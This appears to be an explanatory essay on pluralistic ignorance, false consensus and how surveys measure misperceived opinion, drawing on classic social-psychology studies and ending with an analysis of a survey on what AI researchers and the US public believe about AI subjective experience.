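# Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus in public beliefs about AI risk and AI minds

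## What it means to misjudge what others believe

People have opinions about whether artificial intelligence is dangerous, whether it could become conscious, and whether governments should restrict it. They also have beliefs about what others think about these questions, and a poll that asks only for opinions cannot show whether those beliefs are right. Social psychologists have studied such mistakes for about a century. Most of their research concerns topics far from AI, such as fraternity votes, campus drinking, and speeding tickets, but their terms apply to AI with little difficulty.

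In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, a pharmacist wants the government to license the most powerful AI systems. She assumes that most of her neighbours like the technology or don't care about it, and that at most 300 would agree with her, so she never brings the subject up. In fact, 700 of the 1,000 want the same law. Her view on licensing is a *first-order belief*, a belief about the matter itself. Her guess about her neighbours' views is a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe. Either belief can be wrong even if the other is right.

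One person's bad guess is only a bad guess. To learn whether the town has misread itself, a pollster would put the same question to everybody, average the answers, and subtract the share who really hold the view. The result is the *perception gap*. Say the 700 supporters guess 50% on average and the 300 opponents guess 30%. That makes 44% overall, against a true 70%, so the gap is −26 points, and the minus sign marks an underestimate. (Not everyone subtracts in this order. In *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, a positive score means that people underestimate acceptance.)

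*Pluralistic ignorance* is a shared, systematic error of this kind, in which most members of a group misjudge what the group thinks or does. The *false consensus effect* is the tendency of people who hold a view to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. The town also shows this effect, since supporters guess 20 points higher than opponents.

*Preference falsification* means publicly stating a view other than one's private view because of social or professional pressure. The pharmacist would be doing it if she told her employer over dinner that licensing was a silly idea. Merely keeping quiet would fall short of it. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the local paper sent the 70% figure privately to each household, every guess in town might become accurate, but nobody would know whether the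 neighbours had opened the letter. If the mayor read the figure out at a packed meeting, it would become common knowledge among the people there, because they would all see each other hear it.

### A group that is wrong about itself

In *Social Psychology* (1924), the American social psychologist Floyd Allport described this error as an "illusion of universality of opinions". According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review by the psychologist Dale Miller, Allport thought the illusion arose because people need to know their peers' habitual feelings and practices in order to live among them, but have to infer these from limited and possibly misleading information. The term "pluralistic ignorance" appeared in 1931, in a book Allport wrote with his student Daniel Katz. "Ignorance" is a slightly misleading word, because the members of such a group are confident about where the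 group stands, but wrong. The term applies only to groups, since one member's error may be offset by another's.

Most of the White fraternity members Katz studied told him privately that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep them out. Their other answers explained why most members voted this way even though most favoured admission. Those who favoured it wrongly believed they were in the minority. Katz and a colleague later described the general pattern as one in which "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

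The standard modern demonstration is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), a set of studies of Princeton undergraduates. In one survey, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. Another survey, of 242 students, also asked about the student's friends and varied whether students rated themselves first or last. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt these surveys so that language models could answer them in place of people, reports that the Princeton students consistently rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. The pattern held even for friends, whom they knew well, and not only for the thousands of strangers a student might easily misjudge.

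Any single student may well be less comfortable than the average student, but a representative sample of students can't be less comfortable on average. The test relies on this, so it works only if the sample is representative. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a guide to surveys that the college's psychology students run on their own campus, explains that the actual norm comes from averaging individual attitudes, so the sample has to represent the group.

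Revisiting these results in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) note that the Princeton students overestimated both the level of support for drinking and its uniformity. They also point out that the ratings concern how other students feel about drinking, which is a separate question from how much they drink. A student could know how much others drink and still misjudge how much they approve of it. Similarly, someone could know how many colleagues use a chatbot at work without knowing how many are comfortable using it.

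In an earlier survey, which Schroeder and Prentice also describe, Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz gave students five statements about drinking and asked which one matched their own attitude and which matched the general attitude on campus. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, one that accepted getting drunk occasionally if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but more than 60% chose one of those two to represent the campus. The answers strongly suggest that students misjudged the general attitude on campus, though the difference between the two percentages isn't a perception gap, since nobody in the survey estimated a percentage.

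The effect may be smaller than it appears, because students may make their own answers more respectable than the truth. That would widen the gap between what they report about themselves and what they believe about their peers, even if they judge their peers correctly. Researchers have found young people overestimating their peers' drinking in many countries, beginning with a Nordic study in 1963. *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* asks in its subtitle whether the phenomenon is exaggerated.

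Prentice and Miller also asked 94 students about a campus ban on beer kegs and measured how far each one felt out of step with the others. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, misperception was associated with less willingness to act and more alienation. This correlation offers a possible explanation for the pharmacist's silence, but it comes from one campus and concerns kegs, so it can't establish that a person in her position stays silent for the same reason.

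### Nobody has to lie

Pluralistic ignorance doesn't require people to hide their real views, although something like that happened in the fraternity votes and perhaps happens at a party where everyone drinks and several people would rather not. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* recounts a 1987 study in which Miller and Cathy McFarland considered a familiar classroom scene. A lecturer finishes a difficult passage and invites questions. The students are lost, but each keeps a hand down for fear of asking something stupid. Each sees no other hands and concludes that the others have understood. No student has lied or claimed to follow the lecture. They know that embarrassment explains their own silence, but they take everyone else's silence as a sign of comprehension.

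*The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) presents a computer model of a newly formed group in which every member begins by doing nothing, because nobody has yet had a turn to act. Anyone who privately wants to ask a question therefore starts out surrounded by people who seem not to want to, even though nobody has decided to hide anything. Residents of a town where few people happen to mention AI policy could form a false impression of their neighbors' views in the same way.

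Preference falsification can also occur without pluralistic ignorance. Under harsh censorship, citizens may all praise the government, all know that their neighbours are pretending, and estimate discontent quite well. Evidence that people hide their views on AI therefore doesn't show that they misjudge each other's views, or vice versa.

### Holders and non-holders of a view

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reports four studies with Stanford undergraduates. In the last study, the experimenter asked 80 students who had volunteered for an experiment on "communication techniques" to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and to tally what passers-by said. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse without losing their course credit. Each student privately marked a decision and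 then estimated what share of other students would agree to wear the board.

Of the 80 students, 48 (60%) agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62.2% would agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0%. Each group thought a clear majority would choose as it had. The first group's estimate was about 2 points too high, and the second's was 27 points too low. Another 104 students, who only read about the request and imagined their answer, gave almost the same estimates, 61.4% and 30.4%.

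The effect also appeared on many other subjects. In a questionnaire about habits, traits and expectations, the difference ran in the predicted direction on 32 of the 34 usable items. Some of the strongest results came from expectations about politics and the future. Students who expected the discovery of extraterrestrial life, or a reduction in poverty, gave higher estimates of how many fellow students expected it than students who did not.

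Ross and colleagues stress that the claim is relative. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but the effect requires only that the walker find the choice less odd than other people do. Textbook definitions often drop this qualification. In *False Consensus Effect*, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári describe a bias in which people overestimate how far others share their beliefs. On that wording, the effect looks like the reverse of the pharmacist's mistake, since she underestimates how many people agree with her. Under the relative definition, both errors can occur together. Supporters in her town guess that support is 50% when it is 70%, so they underestimate their own numbers, but they still guess higher than the opponents do.

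Ross and colleagues note that abusive and non-abusive parents alike might underestimate how common child abuse is, which would be pluralistic ignorance, while the abusive parents still gave the higher estimate, which would be false consensus. Their data contain both errors too. Weighting each group's average guess by the group's size gives the average guess for the whole sample, which can be used to calculate the perception gap for the sandwich board request and for four hypothetical choices, each put to 80 students.

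| Choice | Share who made it | Average guess, those who made it | Average guess, those who did not | Average guess, everyone | Perception gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use a filmed remark in an advertisement | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 69.4% | +3 |
| Write a term paper alone rather than in a group | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 63.1% | −17 |
| Pay a speeding fine rather than contest it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 61.0% | +15 |
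| Vote for a cutback in the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 42.6% | +3 |
| Wear the sandwich board | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 49.5% | −11 |

In every row, people who made the choice gave a higher estimate of how many others would make it than people who didn't. The perception gap, however, varies from row to row. It is well above zero for the speeding fine, well below zero for the term paper, and close to zero for the supermarket. The fine is the case most like the pharmacist's. A majority of the students (54%) said they would contest the charge, but even this group guessed that slightly more than half of their peers would pay.

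With 80 students to a row, each true share has a sampling margin of roughly ten points either way. The gaps for the fine and the term paper are larger than that. The gap for the sandwich board is about the same size as the margin and could be due to chance.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* draws the same distinction in statistical terms. False consensus is a positive correlation between how people rate themselves and how they rate others, and pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's real average and the average its members attribute to it. The review counts the Princeton drinking data among the cases where both occur. It also says that assuming others resemble oneself produces no collective error because the mistakes cancel out across a group, but this is true only if the two camps' mistakes balance. They did not balance in the sandwich board study, where the larger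 camp guessed two points too high and the smaller camp 27 points too low.

### Disagreement is a different thing

Experts and the public may hold different views of AI, but that difference involves only first-order beliefs. If 80% of AI researchers and 50% of the public think present chatbots feel nothing, each group may still know the other's figure exactly. In that case, one group may be badly wrong about chatbots, but neither has misjudged the other. Finding a misperception would require asking the public how many researchers hold the view and comparing the answers with what the researchers said. Pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense involves misjudging one's own group, as when researchers are wrong about what researchers think, so even a large error by the public about researchers would not qualify.

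A gap between people's own attitude and the attitude they attribute to others is easy to confuse with a misjudgment of what others believe. In *The Illusion of Disapproval*, the share of secondary school students who accepted tattooed teachers was about 70 percentage points higher than the share who thought teachers accepted them. Part of that gap could reflect a correct perception that teachers are less relaxed about tattoos than teenagers are. But acceptance was also high among practising teachers, which suggests that the students did misjudge them. Among those teachers, the gap between their own attitude and the one they attributed to teachers was about 12 points.

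Inaction is weak evidence of misjudgment for the same reason. If most voters want AI regulated and their parliament has passed no law, the legislators may have misread the voters, or they may know what voters want and have other reasons for waiting. Telling these apart requires asking legislators what they believe voters want.

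## How the errors are measured, and how surveys can produce them

Researchers can calculate both errors from the same two survey questions, one about people's own view and one about how common that view is. As formulas, the two measures are:

perception gap = mean estimate by all respondents − true share

false consensus = mean estimate by holders − mean estimate by non-holders

Suppose 70% of a country's adults support a rule requiring AI companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Supporters guess, on average, that 55% of adults support it, and opponents guess 40%. Supporters make up 70% of the people guessing, so the mean guess is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 40 = 50.5%. The perception gap is 50.5 − 70 = −19.5 points, and false consensus is 55 − 40 = +15 points.

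If everyone in this country raised their guess by 19.5 points, the perception gap would disappear, but false consensus would still be 15 points. False consensus would disappear if everyone guessed 50.5%, but the perception gap would not change.

### Your own opinion as evidence

Ross and colleagues treated false consensus as a mistake. Only one share can be true, so if two camps give different average estimates, at least one is wrong. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accept this but point out that a wrong estimate can come from sound reasoning. They build on an objection the psychologist Robyn Dawes raised in 1989.

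Dawes's argument is easiest to follow with an urn of 100 chips, each blue or red. Every mixture from no blue chips to 100 is equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior), so the best guess for the share of blue chips is 50%. Someone then draws one chip, which is blue. The all-red mixture is now impossible, and mixtures with many blue chips become more likely. The probability of the mixture with 80 blue chips, for instance, rises from about 1% to about 1.6%. Averaging over all the mixtures with their new probabilities gives a best guess of two thirds. A red chip would have given one third. For a large urn, the best guess for the share of blue chips after drawing *n* chips, *k* of them blue, is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

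A person's own opinion is like one chip from the urn. Someone who supports the testing rule and knows nothing about anyone else's opinion has a sample of one supporter, and should estimate that two thirds of people support it. An opponent should estimate one third. Their estimates would differ by 33 points, though neither person would have reasoned badly. The two camps' estimates in the sandwich board study, 62.2% and 33.0%, were close to these figures.

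People usually know more than this, and each opinion should count for less as they learn of others. Under the same rule, changing one answer in a sample of *n* moves the estimate by 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 4.5 points when *n* is 20. The 15-point difference in the invented example would be appropriate for people who knew a random sample of four or five opinions, including their own. People may know about that many opinions on a subject that rarely comes up in conversation.

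A group can also underestimate support even when each member reasons soundly from their own opinion alone. If the 70% who support the rule all guess that two thirds of people support it, and the 30% who oppose it all guess one third, the mean guess is 56.7%, a perception gap of about −13 points.

### A stricter test

The optimal difference between the two camps' estimates depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. An experimenter can control this when people estimate the contents of an urn, but not when they estimate public opinion, so nobody can say exactly how far apart the estimates should be on a single question. Krueger and Clement therefore ask each person many questions. For each one, they subtract the true share from the person's estimate. They then calculate the correlation, across questions, between these errors and the person's own answers.

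Someone who gives their own opinions the right weight will still make errors, but these should be no higher, on average, for views they hold than for views they reject. A positive correlation between a person's own answers and their errors means that they overestimate agreement with the views they hold, relative to those they reject. Krueger and Clement call this the truly false consensus effect.

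They illustrate it with a filmgoer who likes actors A, B and C and dislikes D. The table shows two sets of guesses the filmgoer might make about how many people like each actor.

| Actor | True share | Filmgoer's view | Bold guess | Error | Cautious guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | likes | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| B | 70% | likes | 80% | +10 | 60% | −10 |
| C | 30% | likes | 80% | +50 | 60% | +30 |
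| D | 30% | dislikes | 20% | −10 | 40% | +10 |

In both sets, the filmgoer expects others to share their taste. The bold guesses overdo this, and the correlation between errors and tastes is 0.66. The correlation is −0.17 for the cautious guesses, so they show no truly false consensus, even though the filmgoer is just as wrong about which actors are popular.

In their first experiment, 122 Brown University undergraduates agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated how many people would agree with each. The questionnaire's manual gave the true national shares. On all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher mean estimate than students who disagreed, though only 19 of the differences were statistically significant under a strict test. The average truly false correlation was small, at 0.16, but clearly above zero.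 It didn't fall when the experimenters explained the bias to students beforehand, or when they showed students the correct figure after every guess.

Projection made the students' estimates somewhat more accurate. The correlation between their estimates and the true shares was only 0.07, and it fell to almost zero once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. But unusual students projected as much as typical ones, when they should have projected less.

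A weakness of the first experiment is that the students were estimating agreement among adults in general, but the people they knew best were other students. If they generalised from campus to the country, they would overestimate agreement with statements that students tend to endorse, and they would tend to endorse those statements themselves. This could produce a positive correlation even if nobody gave special weight to their own opinion.

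The second experiment avoids the problem. Ninety-seven students responded to one statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and estimated how many people would agree. A computer then showed each student the answer of another participant, supposedly picked at random. Students who agreed and saw someone disagree had the same evidence, one yes and one no, as students who disagreed and saw someone agree. The two groups should have given the same estimate, but the first group's average was 58.9% and the second group's was 47.2%. Across all the students, estimates differed by 21 percentage points depending on the student's own answer, and by less than 10 depending on the stranger's.

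In a third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich board study and imagined meeting participants who had agreed to wear the board, first one, then three, then twenty. By Dawes's rule, everyone's final estimate of the share of people who would agree should have been above 90%, whatever they would have done themselves. The average was 67% among those who would have worn the board and 52% among those who would have refused. Some may have doubted that twenty students in a row would say yes. But when another 97 students did the equivalent task with an urn, three quarters kept their guess at 50% after drawing one blue chip. People who ignore a single chip are probably not applying Dawes's rule when they rely heavily on their own single opinion.

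So Dawes was right that a difference between the two camps' guesses doesn't prove bias, but people seem to rely on their own views more than his argument justifies. A poll with one question about AI can't show how much of the difference is justified. It also can't show whether people's views influence their guesses or the reverse. Krueger and Clement note that people might adopt a view because they think it is common, which would produce the same difference.

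### The pull toward the middle

Perception gaps have a different problem, which is that people tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones when they are unsure of them. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) lists experiments that found this when people estimated the share of dots on a screen that were one colour, and the share of letters in a sequence that were A. Prejudice and media coverage are implausible explanations for these errors.

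They offer a model with two parts. People represent a proportion as odds, on a logarithmic scale, and they shift uncertain impressions toward what they consider a typical value. The odds of a view are the share who hold it divided by the share who don't, so a 70% view has odds of 70/30, or about 2.33. The log-odds are the logarithm of that number, about 0.85. A share of 50% has log-odds of zero, and smaller shares have negative log-odds. The model is then a weighted average:

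log-odds of the estimate = *w* × log-odds of the true share + (1 − *w*) × log-odds of the typical share

If the typical share is 50%, the last term is zero and the model simply shrinks the log-odds of the true share. Take *w* = ½. For a 70% view, the log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.42, which converts back to about 60%. For a 5% view, they go from −2.94 to −1.47, which converts back to about 19%. (A shortcut is to take the square root of the odds.)

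| True share | Estimate with log-odds halved | Apparent perception gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | +8 |
| 5% | 19% | +14 |
| 20% | 33% | +13 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 60% | −10 |
| 90% | 75% | −15 |

Every majority in the table looks underestimated and every minority looks overestimated, even with no social cause. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes a similar pattern in a 2026 study, where participants underestimated how many people have common climate-friendly habits and overestimated how many have rarer ones.

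The adjustment can be sensible. Landy and colleagues give the example of guessing what share of Americans are Cambodian American. The true figure is about 0.07%. A person who has met hardly any Cambodian Americans might suspect that their experience is unrepresentative, since most groups that people ask about are much larger, and so guess higher than their experience suggests.

Landy and colleagues tested the model on two large surveys. One was a 2014 poll by the research company Ipsos MORI, in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of their country's population was Muslim, unemployed, over 65 and so on. The other was the European Social Survey, in which 38,339 people in 20 countries estimated the foreign-born share of the population. The estimates were too high for small shares and too low for large ones in 95 of 98 cases in the first survey and 19 of 20 in the second.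 They typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points in the Ipsos data and 9 in the European data, and from the model's predictions by 6 and 5.

The correction can even reverse a finding. People in all 14 Ipsos countries overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight, and commentators had often blamed such errors on fear or the media. But in most of those countries the estimates were lower than the model predicts for a group of that size, so any distortion specific to immigration would have lowered the guesses.

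*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same explanation to Americans' estimates of African American, Latino, Muslim, Asian and Jewish populations. Perhaps the most intuitive evidence is a spring 2025 YouGov poll that asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the size of five groups, including pet owners and car owners. People underestimated both of these large groups. Few can have strong feelings about how many Americans own a car, so such feelings are unlikely to explain that error.

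### Is it only the survey answer?

The perception gap is a product of the survey if people perceive a group's size correctly and shift toward 50% only when asked for a number, but it is real if their perception is itself wrong. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that both happen. Their participants looked at sets of Black and White faces and judged how many were Black. When the true share was 45%, the average estimate was above 50%, which a pull toward a value between 0% and 50% can't produce. Kardosh and Sklar think minority faces stand out and so take up more room in memory.

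They also found that participants overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by more than a 25% share of White faces. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) had objected in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones, and that only one experiment supported an additional social effect. Kardosh and Sklar now cite a preregistered replication of that experiment, which weakens the objection. Opinions aren't visible the way faces are, so it's unclear how much of this applies to beliefs about AI.

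Landy and colleagues fitted their model to averages for whole countries, because individuals' Ipsos answers were not public, and they don't claim that it is the best model of its kind. They also leave open whether people vote and argue according to the number they would give a pollster or the impression behind it. A good fit doesn't show what causes the errors, because the average would also lie between the truth and 50% if some respondents knew the answer and the rest typed 50 because they had no idea.

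Even so, the model gives a useful baseline. In the invented example, halving the log-odds accounts for a fall from 70% to about 60%, so only about 10 of the 19.5 points need another explanation. Shrinking toward 50% cannot produce an estimate on the wrong side of 50%, such as the average guess of 44% in the pharmacist's town, where the truth was 70%. Either those guesses shrank toward a typical value below 50%, or people really misjudged their neighbors. The forecasts of AI consciousness in the next section need the same check.

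The right amount of shrinking is rarely obvious, and *w* = ½ is only an illustration. Researchers can estimate the amount by asking the same respondents about neutral groups of known size. If 70% of people own pets and 70% support AI regulation, but respondents estimate 60% for pet owners and 50% for regulation supporters, the ten-point difference between the estimates is the part of the error worth explaining.

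### When the two questions differ

Any difference between the question about people's own views and the question about others' views becomes part of the measured perception gap. Suppose pollsters ask people whether they support "requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI systems", and then how many others support "regulating AI". Respondents might estimate support for regulating AI accurately and still seem to misjudge support for safety tests.

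Identical words don't fully solve this, because people can read them differently. One person may take "regulating AI" to mean safety tests, and another a ban on chatbots. Each might be right about how many people support the policy they have in mind. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports an experiment in which participants answered either a general or a specific version of the same question. The general version, which left more room for interpretation, produced more false consensus. In further studies, people who made different choices had interpreted the options differently, and people tended to make the same choice when the researchers led them to interpret the options the same way.

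People differ even in what they mean by ordinary nouns. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The same person asked twice gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only half the time. Participants expected more agreement than there was. People probably differ at least as much over what "conscious" or "dangerous" means.

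Leaving out undecided respondents can also create an apparent gap between actual and perceived support. Say 56% of adults support a rule, 24% oppose it and 20% don't know. A pollster who leaves out the undecided will report 70% support, since 56 is 70% of 80. A respondent who knows that 56% of adults support the rule will then appear to underestimate support by 14 points. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to divide 100 adults among supporters, opponents and the undecided. This also makes respondents trade one estimate off against another. YouGov notes that its own surveys don't require estimates for related groups to add up to 100%, so respondents can drift toward the middle on each one.

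Explaining percentages to respondents can change their estimates. In the 2025 experiment, YouGov told a random half of its respondents that the United States has about 260 million adults and that 3% of them would be 7.8 million, roughly the population of Washington State. YouGov also gave a similar comparison for 20%. The note didn't mention any of the five groups, but it generally lowered the estimates. They became more accurate for transgender people and gun owners and less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and the average error rose.

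Krueger and Clement cite earlier research finding that false consensus is smaller when people give their own view before estimating other people's, when they judge many items, and when the group whose views they estimate is broad.

### When the "true" share is wrong

The share of people who say they hold a view, which researchers compare with respondents' guesses, can also be wrong. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Others have never thought about AI licensing and pick "support" because it sounds reasonable. If 60% of adults really favour a rule and another 10% say yes for reasons like these, the poll will show 70%, and a correct guess of 60% will look like an underestimate. To check for this, researchers can reverse the statement for half the sample, offer a "no opinion" option and ask how strongly people feel.

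Socially desirable answers have a similar effect, as they may have had in the surveys on campus drinking. If worrying about AI sounds responsible, some people will report more worry than they feel. In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, students tended to endorse the more desirable statements, but adjusting for desirability left the consensus effects unchanged. That is reassuring about false consensus but offers little reassurance about perception gaps, because a shift in everyone's reported views changes the "true" share without necessarily changing the difference between the two camps' guesses.

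Whether an estimate is too high or too low also depends on which group the question refers to. In Krueger and Clement's second experiment, 61% of the students agreed that criticism hurts them terribly, compared with 47% in the national data. A student's guess of 55% would therefore be too low for the students but too high for the country.

An unbalanced sample can also hide a gap. Suppose the survey about the testing rule recruited equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and the two camps guessed 55% and 40% as before. The mean guess would be 47.5%. The gap is only −2.5 points when measured against the 50% support in the sample, but −22.5 when measured against the real 70%. Weighting the camps by their real sizes gives the correct gap of −19.5. False consensus is 15 points in every case because it doesn't depend on the camps' sizes.

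### Guesses that cost nothing

Most respondents have no reason to think hard about a percentage, and nothing happens to them if they are wrong. Some type the first number that comes to mind, and others may use the question to express a mood, such as disgust with the other side. To test for this, researchers can promise a random half of the sample money for accurate estimates. If the errors are smaller in that half, carelessness or venting caused some of the original error. If they aren't, people may believe their numbers, or they may be trying hard but lack the information to do better.

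It therefore helps to ask people how sure they are, since pluralistic ignorance involves confident error. Someone who answers 50% but says it could be anywhere from 20% to 80% isn't confidently wrong.

### A checklist for any claimed gap

1. Did the researchers ask people about their own view and about other people's views in the same specific words, and treat the undecided in the same way both times?
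2. Does the sample represent the group whose views people were estimating?
3. Does the "true" share hold up when the researchers reverse the statement, offer a "no opinion" option or let people answer anonymously?
4. Is the gap larger than sampling error?
5. Is it larger than the pull toward the middle would produce, judging by the same people's estimates for neutral groups of similar size? Is the mean estimate on the wrong side of 50%?
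6. Does the gap remain when people earn money for accuracy, and among those who say they are sure?
7. If the claim is about false consensus, is the difference between the camps more than people could justify by using their own view as evidence? Answering this takes many questions per person, or an experiment that gives people with different views the same evidence.

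## What people think others believe about AI consciousness

When asked to guess a percentage, AI researchers seem to think their colleagues expect conscious AI sooner than those colleagues do, and the American public seems to make the same mistake about itself. The median guess is exactly right in both groups when the question asks for a year instead.

These results come from a May 2024 survey that Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 825 US adults recruited through Prolific. They defined subjective experience for all respondents as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. Respondents could hover over the phrase to see the definition again.

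Roughly half of each group gave the percentage likelihood that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and that one would exist in 2034 and in 2100. The other half named the years by which such a system would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. Each respondent then saw one of these questions again (the one about 2034 or the one about 50%) and guessed the "typical (median) response" of AI experts and of the US public. A footnote defined "AI experts" as researchers who publish at AI and machine learning conferences.

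The two groups' own forecasts were similar. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience already existed, a 25% chance for 2034 and a 70% chance for 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. In both groups, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050. The guesses about these forecasts were often well off:

| Who guessed | About whom | True median, chance by 2034 | Mean guess | Median guess | True median, year of 50% chance | Median guess |
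|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Researchers | 25% | 43.8% | 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Researchers | Public | 30% | 52.8% | 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| Public | Researchers | 25% | 48.2% | 50% | 2050 | 2035 |
| Public | Public | 30% | 43.9% | 40% | 2050 | 2050 |

A perception gap is normally the difference between how many people are thought to hold a view and how many actually do. Here people guessed a group's median forecast, so the nearest equivalent is the mean guess minus the actual median. On the 2034 question, researchers on average overestimated the researchers' median by 19 points and the public's by 23. The public overestimated its own median by 14 points and the researchers' by 23. With 269 researchers and 385 members of the public guessing, all four gaps are far larger than sampling error.

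### A pull toward 50%

Both true medians for 2034 are below 50%, so people who are unsure and drift toward the middle of the scale will guess too high. If the log-odds model of Landy and colleagues applies to such guesses, halving the log-odds moves the researchers' median from 25% to 37% and the public's from 30% to 40%. The public's median guess about itself was 40%. Researchers' mean guess about researchers was 7 points above the model's prediction, and each group's guess about the other was 12 or 13 points above it. A stronger pull toward the middle would explain more of the error, but a pull strong enough to turn 25% into the public's guess of 48% would mean that the guess reflected almost nothing people knew about researchers.

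The researchers' mean guess about the public was 52.8%, which is on the wrong side of 50%, so a pull toward 50% can't fully explain it. But the sampling margin is about three points either way, so their true mean guess might be 50%.

The scoring also inflates the gaps, because Dreksler and colleagues compare the mean guess with the median forecast. Many people gave low forecasts for 2034 and a few gave very high ones, so the researchers' mean forecast was 34% although their median was 25%. If every researcher had guessed that colleagues would answer as they had themselves, the median guess would have matched the median forecast. But the mean guess would have been 34%, and the comparison would have shown an overestimate of 9 points. The same effect accounts for 6 points of the public's 14-point gap.

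Comparing medians with medians avoids this problem. The public then overestimates itself by only 10 points, but the researchers' error grows, because their median guess about their colleagues was 50%, twice the true figure.

Some researchers may have typed 50 because they had no idea. If three quarters had done so and the rest had known the right answer, the mean guess would have been 43.75%, exactly the mean observed. But those guesses would have had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the test statistics imply one of about 26, so a good number of researchers must have guessed either above 50% or below 25%. The explanation also fails for the public's guesses about itself. About 70% of people would have to have typed 50, which would have made the median guess 50% rather than 40%.

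The stronger evidence against a real error comes from comparing the two formats. Among researchers who answered in percentages, the median guess was that a typical colleague gives conscious AI a 50% chance by 2034. Among those who answered in years, the median guess was that a typical colleague expects a 50% chance by 2050. But respondents' own forecasts did not differ significantly between the formats once Dreksler and colleagues had fitted a curve to each person's answers, so the percentage scale probably raised the guesses about colleagues. Dreksler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the errors come from the question format or from something specific to beliefs about AI experience.

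People could have achieved the perfect score in the year format without knowing anything about each other's forecasts. If everyone gives their own forecast as their guess about the group, the median guess will equal the median forecast. And 2050 is a round number that people could easily pick both for themselves and for others.

Respondents did not rate their confidence in their guesses about other people, so the survey can't show whether those who guessed wrong were confident or unsure. They did rate their confidence in their own forecasts, and the average in both groups was just above 50%, which the scale labelled "somewhat confident".

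### Each group thinks the other expects it sooner

The scale is a less likely explanation for the guesses about the other group, because these were similar in both formats. Members of the public who answered in percentages typically guessed that researchers would put the chance at 50% by 2034, and those who answered in years typically guessed that researchers would name 2035. Both guesses are about 15 years too early. The researchers' median guesses about the public were nearly as consistent, at 50% by 2034 in the percentage format and a 50% chance by 2040 in the year format.

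Respondents answered the year question in a blank box, so their answers could not drift toward the midpoint of a scale. Those who wrote 2035 or 2040 for the other group gave a median guess of 2050 for their own group.

All four mean guesses in years, which range from 2067 to 2118, are earlier than the mean forecasts they should be compared with. The mean forecast year for a 50% chance was 2101 among researchers and 2179 among the public. The mean guesses seem to contradict the result above because they are all later than 2050, but a few respondents wrote very distant years, which raised the means of both the guesses and the forecasts.

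Researchers also guessed, on average, that the public would give a higher chance of AI consciousness by 2034 than researchers would. The public's average guesses were the other way around, so at least one group is wrong. A pull toward 50% would not explain this, because it would bring two guesses closer together without reversing their order.

The public's belief is partly right, since researchers were more open to conscious AI in the long run. Their median chance that it would never exist was 10%, compared with 25% among the public, and they gave a higher chance that it would exist by 2100. Someone who correctly understood that AI researchers take the idea seriously could easily assume that they also expect it soon. People may also have pictured the heads of AI companies, despite the footnote. Of the researchers who stated where they worked, 78% named academia and fewer than one in five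 named industry.

These errors are about another group, so they are not strictly pluralistic ignorance, but they may still affect what people believe. Both groups rated technical AI researchers among the most important sources of expertise for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* describes experiments in which people attributed more consciousness to an imaginary AI system when they read that experts considered it conscious. If people's real beliefs about experts have the same effect, the public's mistake about researchers would make conscious AI seem more plausible to them.

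### How solid are the true figures?

Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The email said the survey was related to AI but didn't mention consciousness, so interest in consciousness probably didn't determine who opened it. Still, with such a low response rate, the median is an imperfect measure of what the field thinks.

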